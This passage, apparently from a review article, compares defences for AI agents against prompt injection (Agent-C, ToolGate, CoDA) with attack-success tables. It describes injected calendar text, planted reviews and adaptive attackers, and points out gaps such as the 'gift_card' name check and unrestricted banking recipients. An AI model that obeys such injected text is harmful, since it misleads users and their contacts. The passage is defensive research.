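3. A program for solving logical formulas checks whether the extended record can still satisfy all the rules.
4. If it can't, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call. After a set number of failures, it returns an error.

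With openly available models, Agent-C can check a call while the model is still writing it, using a form of constrained decoding. With models behind a commercial interface, it can only check the finished call, and it has to ask the model again if it rejects that call. Shihab and colleagues used a similar refund rule to study how restrictions distort a model's choices, whereas Agent-C only decides whether a call may run.

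The tests used simulated shop and airline customers. In the 17 harmful tests for each setting, the customer tried to get the agent to break the rules, for instance by asking for another person's order.

| Model and setting | Harm without Agent-C | Harm with Agent-C | Task completion without | Task completion with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 29.4% | 0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 11.8% | 0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
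| GPT-5, shop | 3.9% | 0% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 2.0% | 0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 13.7% | 0% | 25.5% | 53.3% |

Kamath and colleagues count an outcome as harmful only if the agent broke a rule, so an agent that can't break the rules scores zero by definition. The task completion figures are more informative because they show that the rules didn't interfere with ordinary work. Part of the gain probably comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task finished by breaking a rule.

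The attacker in these tests was the customer, so the tests don't measure protection against injected text that the agent finds while working for an honest customer. Agent-C checks calls rather than text, so its rules would still apply, but some would help much less. The identification rule is satisfied once an honest customer has logged in, so it wouldn't stop injected text from getting the agent to look up or cancel one of that customer's orders. A rule that restricts a call's arguments protects better. Agent-C's refund rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, which would stop injected text from diverting the money to another bank account. As printed, though, the rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so another check has to establish whose card it is.

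*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition and a *postcondition*, a test that its result must pass. It ranks the tools by relevance, excludes those whose preconditions don't hold given the facts verified so far, and chooses at random among the rest, favouring the higher-ranked ones. After the call, ToolGate discards the result if it fails the postcondition, for example because it is empty or has the wrong format.

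ToolGate's precondition and postcondition checks made GPT-5.2 more reliable on a set of tasks with real-world tools. It completed 57.0% of them with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% with neither. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls on these tasks, most of them before they ran. These results don't measure resistance to attack. A precondition can stop a call made out of order, but a correctly formatted result can still contain an attacker's instructions.

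### CoDA: restricting names and recipients during generation

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, restrict both the tool and its most sensitive arguments. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and revise it over many steps instead of writing from left to right. If the user asks the agent to share a report with Alice, the policy might allow only the sharing tool and only Alice as the recipient. At each revision, CoDA does the following:

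1. The model predicts the complete tool call.
2. The software finds the tool name and the protected arguments in this draft.
3. It suppresses every token in those places that doesn't fit an allowed value, and leaves the rest of the draft alone.
4. The model continues from the corrected draft. If the tool name has changed, it also rewrites the arguments meant for the old tool.

The software checks complete values because checking each token separately could allow tokens from different values to be combined. For example, if the allowed values "Alice" and "Bob" are split into "Al" + "ice" and "B" + "ob", separate checks would also allow "Alob".

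A person or a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads any outside text, so injected text can't change the policy.

Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo against an adaptive attacker, a program that revised the injected text in response to the agent's behaviour and could make up to 100 attempts per test. The table shows the results for DiffusionGemma, an open model with 26 billion parameters. People had checked and revised one set of policies over several rounds, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other in a single attempt.

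| Tasks | Attack success: no policy | Revised policy | GPT-5.6 policy | Completion under attack: no policy | Revised policy | GPT-5.6 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 67% | 52% |
| Office | 29% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Travel | 74% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 69% | 66% |
| Banking | 78% | 0% | 12% | 54% | 44% | 55% |

Attacks on the same unprotected model succeeded in 95% of the Slack tests when the attacker adapted, but in only 5% with AgentDojo's fixed wording. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating low success for fixed attacks as evidence of security, and cites a study in which adaptive attacks defeated eight defences more than half the time. The AgentDojo and AgentDyn results for the tool filter come from fixed attacks, so they may be too favourable. An adaptive attack couldn't give the agent a tool that the filter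 had removed, but it could make the agent misuse the tools it still has.

Banking is the exception in the table, probably because of how the policies are designed. CoDA takes the allowed recipients from the user's request. If the request is to pay the bill in a certain file, the recipient's account number is in the file, which an attacker might control, and CoDA's banking version leaves the recipient unrestricted. The revised policies stopped these attacks but lowered task completion by about ten percentage points, probably because they withheld tools that some tasks needed.

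In the office and travel tasks, CoDA can also accept values from approved fields in tool results, such as an address from the contact list, and it blocks an action until it has such a value. This lets the agent use some of what it observes without taking a recipient from the text of a message. It is safe only if attackers can't write to the approved fields.

Applying the same revised policy only at the last revision reduced task completion sharply, to 35% on Slack and zero in banking, presumably because the model could not adapt the rest of the call to the correction.

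A simpler defence, a separate model that checked for injections, came close to CoDA. Attacks succeeded 0% to 6% of the time, and the agent completed 55% to 67% of tasks. In banking, 6% of attacks got past this check, while 9% to 12.5% got past CoDA using policies from three language models, though with 144 tests the difference could be chance. CoDA's restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack, so they should remain more effective as attacks improve. Nobody has yet shown this for frontier models, which CoDA was not built for. Frontier models could enforce similar lists of tools and recipients through ordinary constrained decoding.

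### A fixed recipient and a free message

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example of what remains possible when the tools and the recipient are beyond the attacker's reach. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before reading anything, the assistant commits to two calls:

- `calendar.read(today)`
- `email.write(BODY, "john.doe@company.com")`

Anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text in the calendar. That text can't make the assistant write to a different address or delete a file, but it can change the body of the message. The user's boss might receive a false schedule, or a request to approve something, from the user's real address. If the boss also uses an assistant, the message could contain instructions for that assistant too.

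Fixing the recipient helps even less when the attacker is the recipient. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's e-mail, the attacker's address is the correct one, and the injected text might lead the assistant to include confidential information from other messages.

A designer can reduce the risk by limiting what the slot can contain. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, could copy meeting times and titles into a fixed layout. An attacker would then control only the title of their own invitation, but the assistant could no longer summarise the day or explain a clash. For sorting files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each file to a separate model that can answer only yes or no. Instructions hidden in a file could then send that file to the wrong folder, but they couldn't affect the other files.

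The same idea applies to what the agent reads. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tests a method that parses tool results and adds a further check. The method allowed at most one successful attack per 100 completed tasks, compared with three to six for the tool filter. It works better when the agent needs a date or a price than when it needs to understand a long message.

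CoDA also has some rules for free text. On Slack, it can block links that don't come from the user's request or an approved source. In one version of the office tasks, it blocks passages and number codes copied from protected e-mails. Both rules match particular strings, so neither detects whether a message is misleading. A person could review each message before the assistant sends it. This is fairly easy on a screen but much harder with a voice assistant, and tired reviewers approve messages they shouldn't.

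Some attacks don't need a tool call, because the agent's answer to the user is also free text. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, a planted review could contain an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. CoDA can stop the answer from naming a hotel that appears only in reviews. But it allows hotels that also appear in the search results, so the review could still influence which of those the agent recommends.
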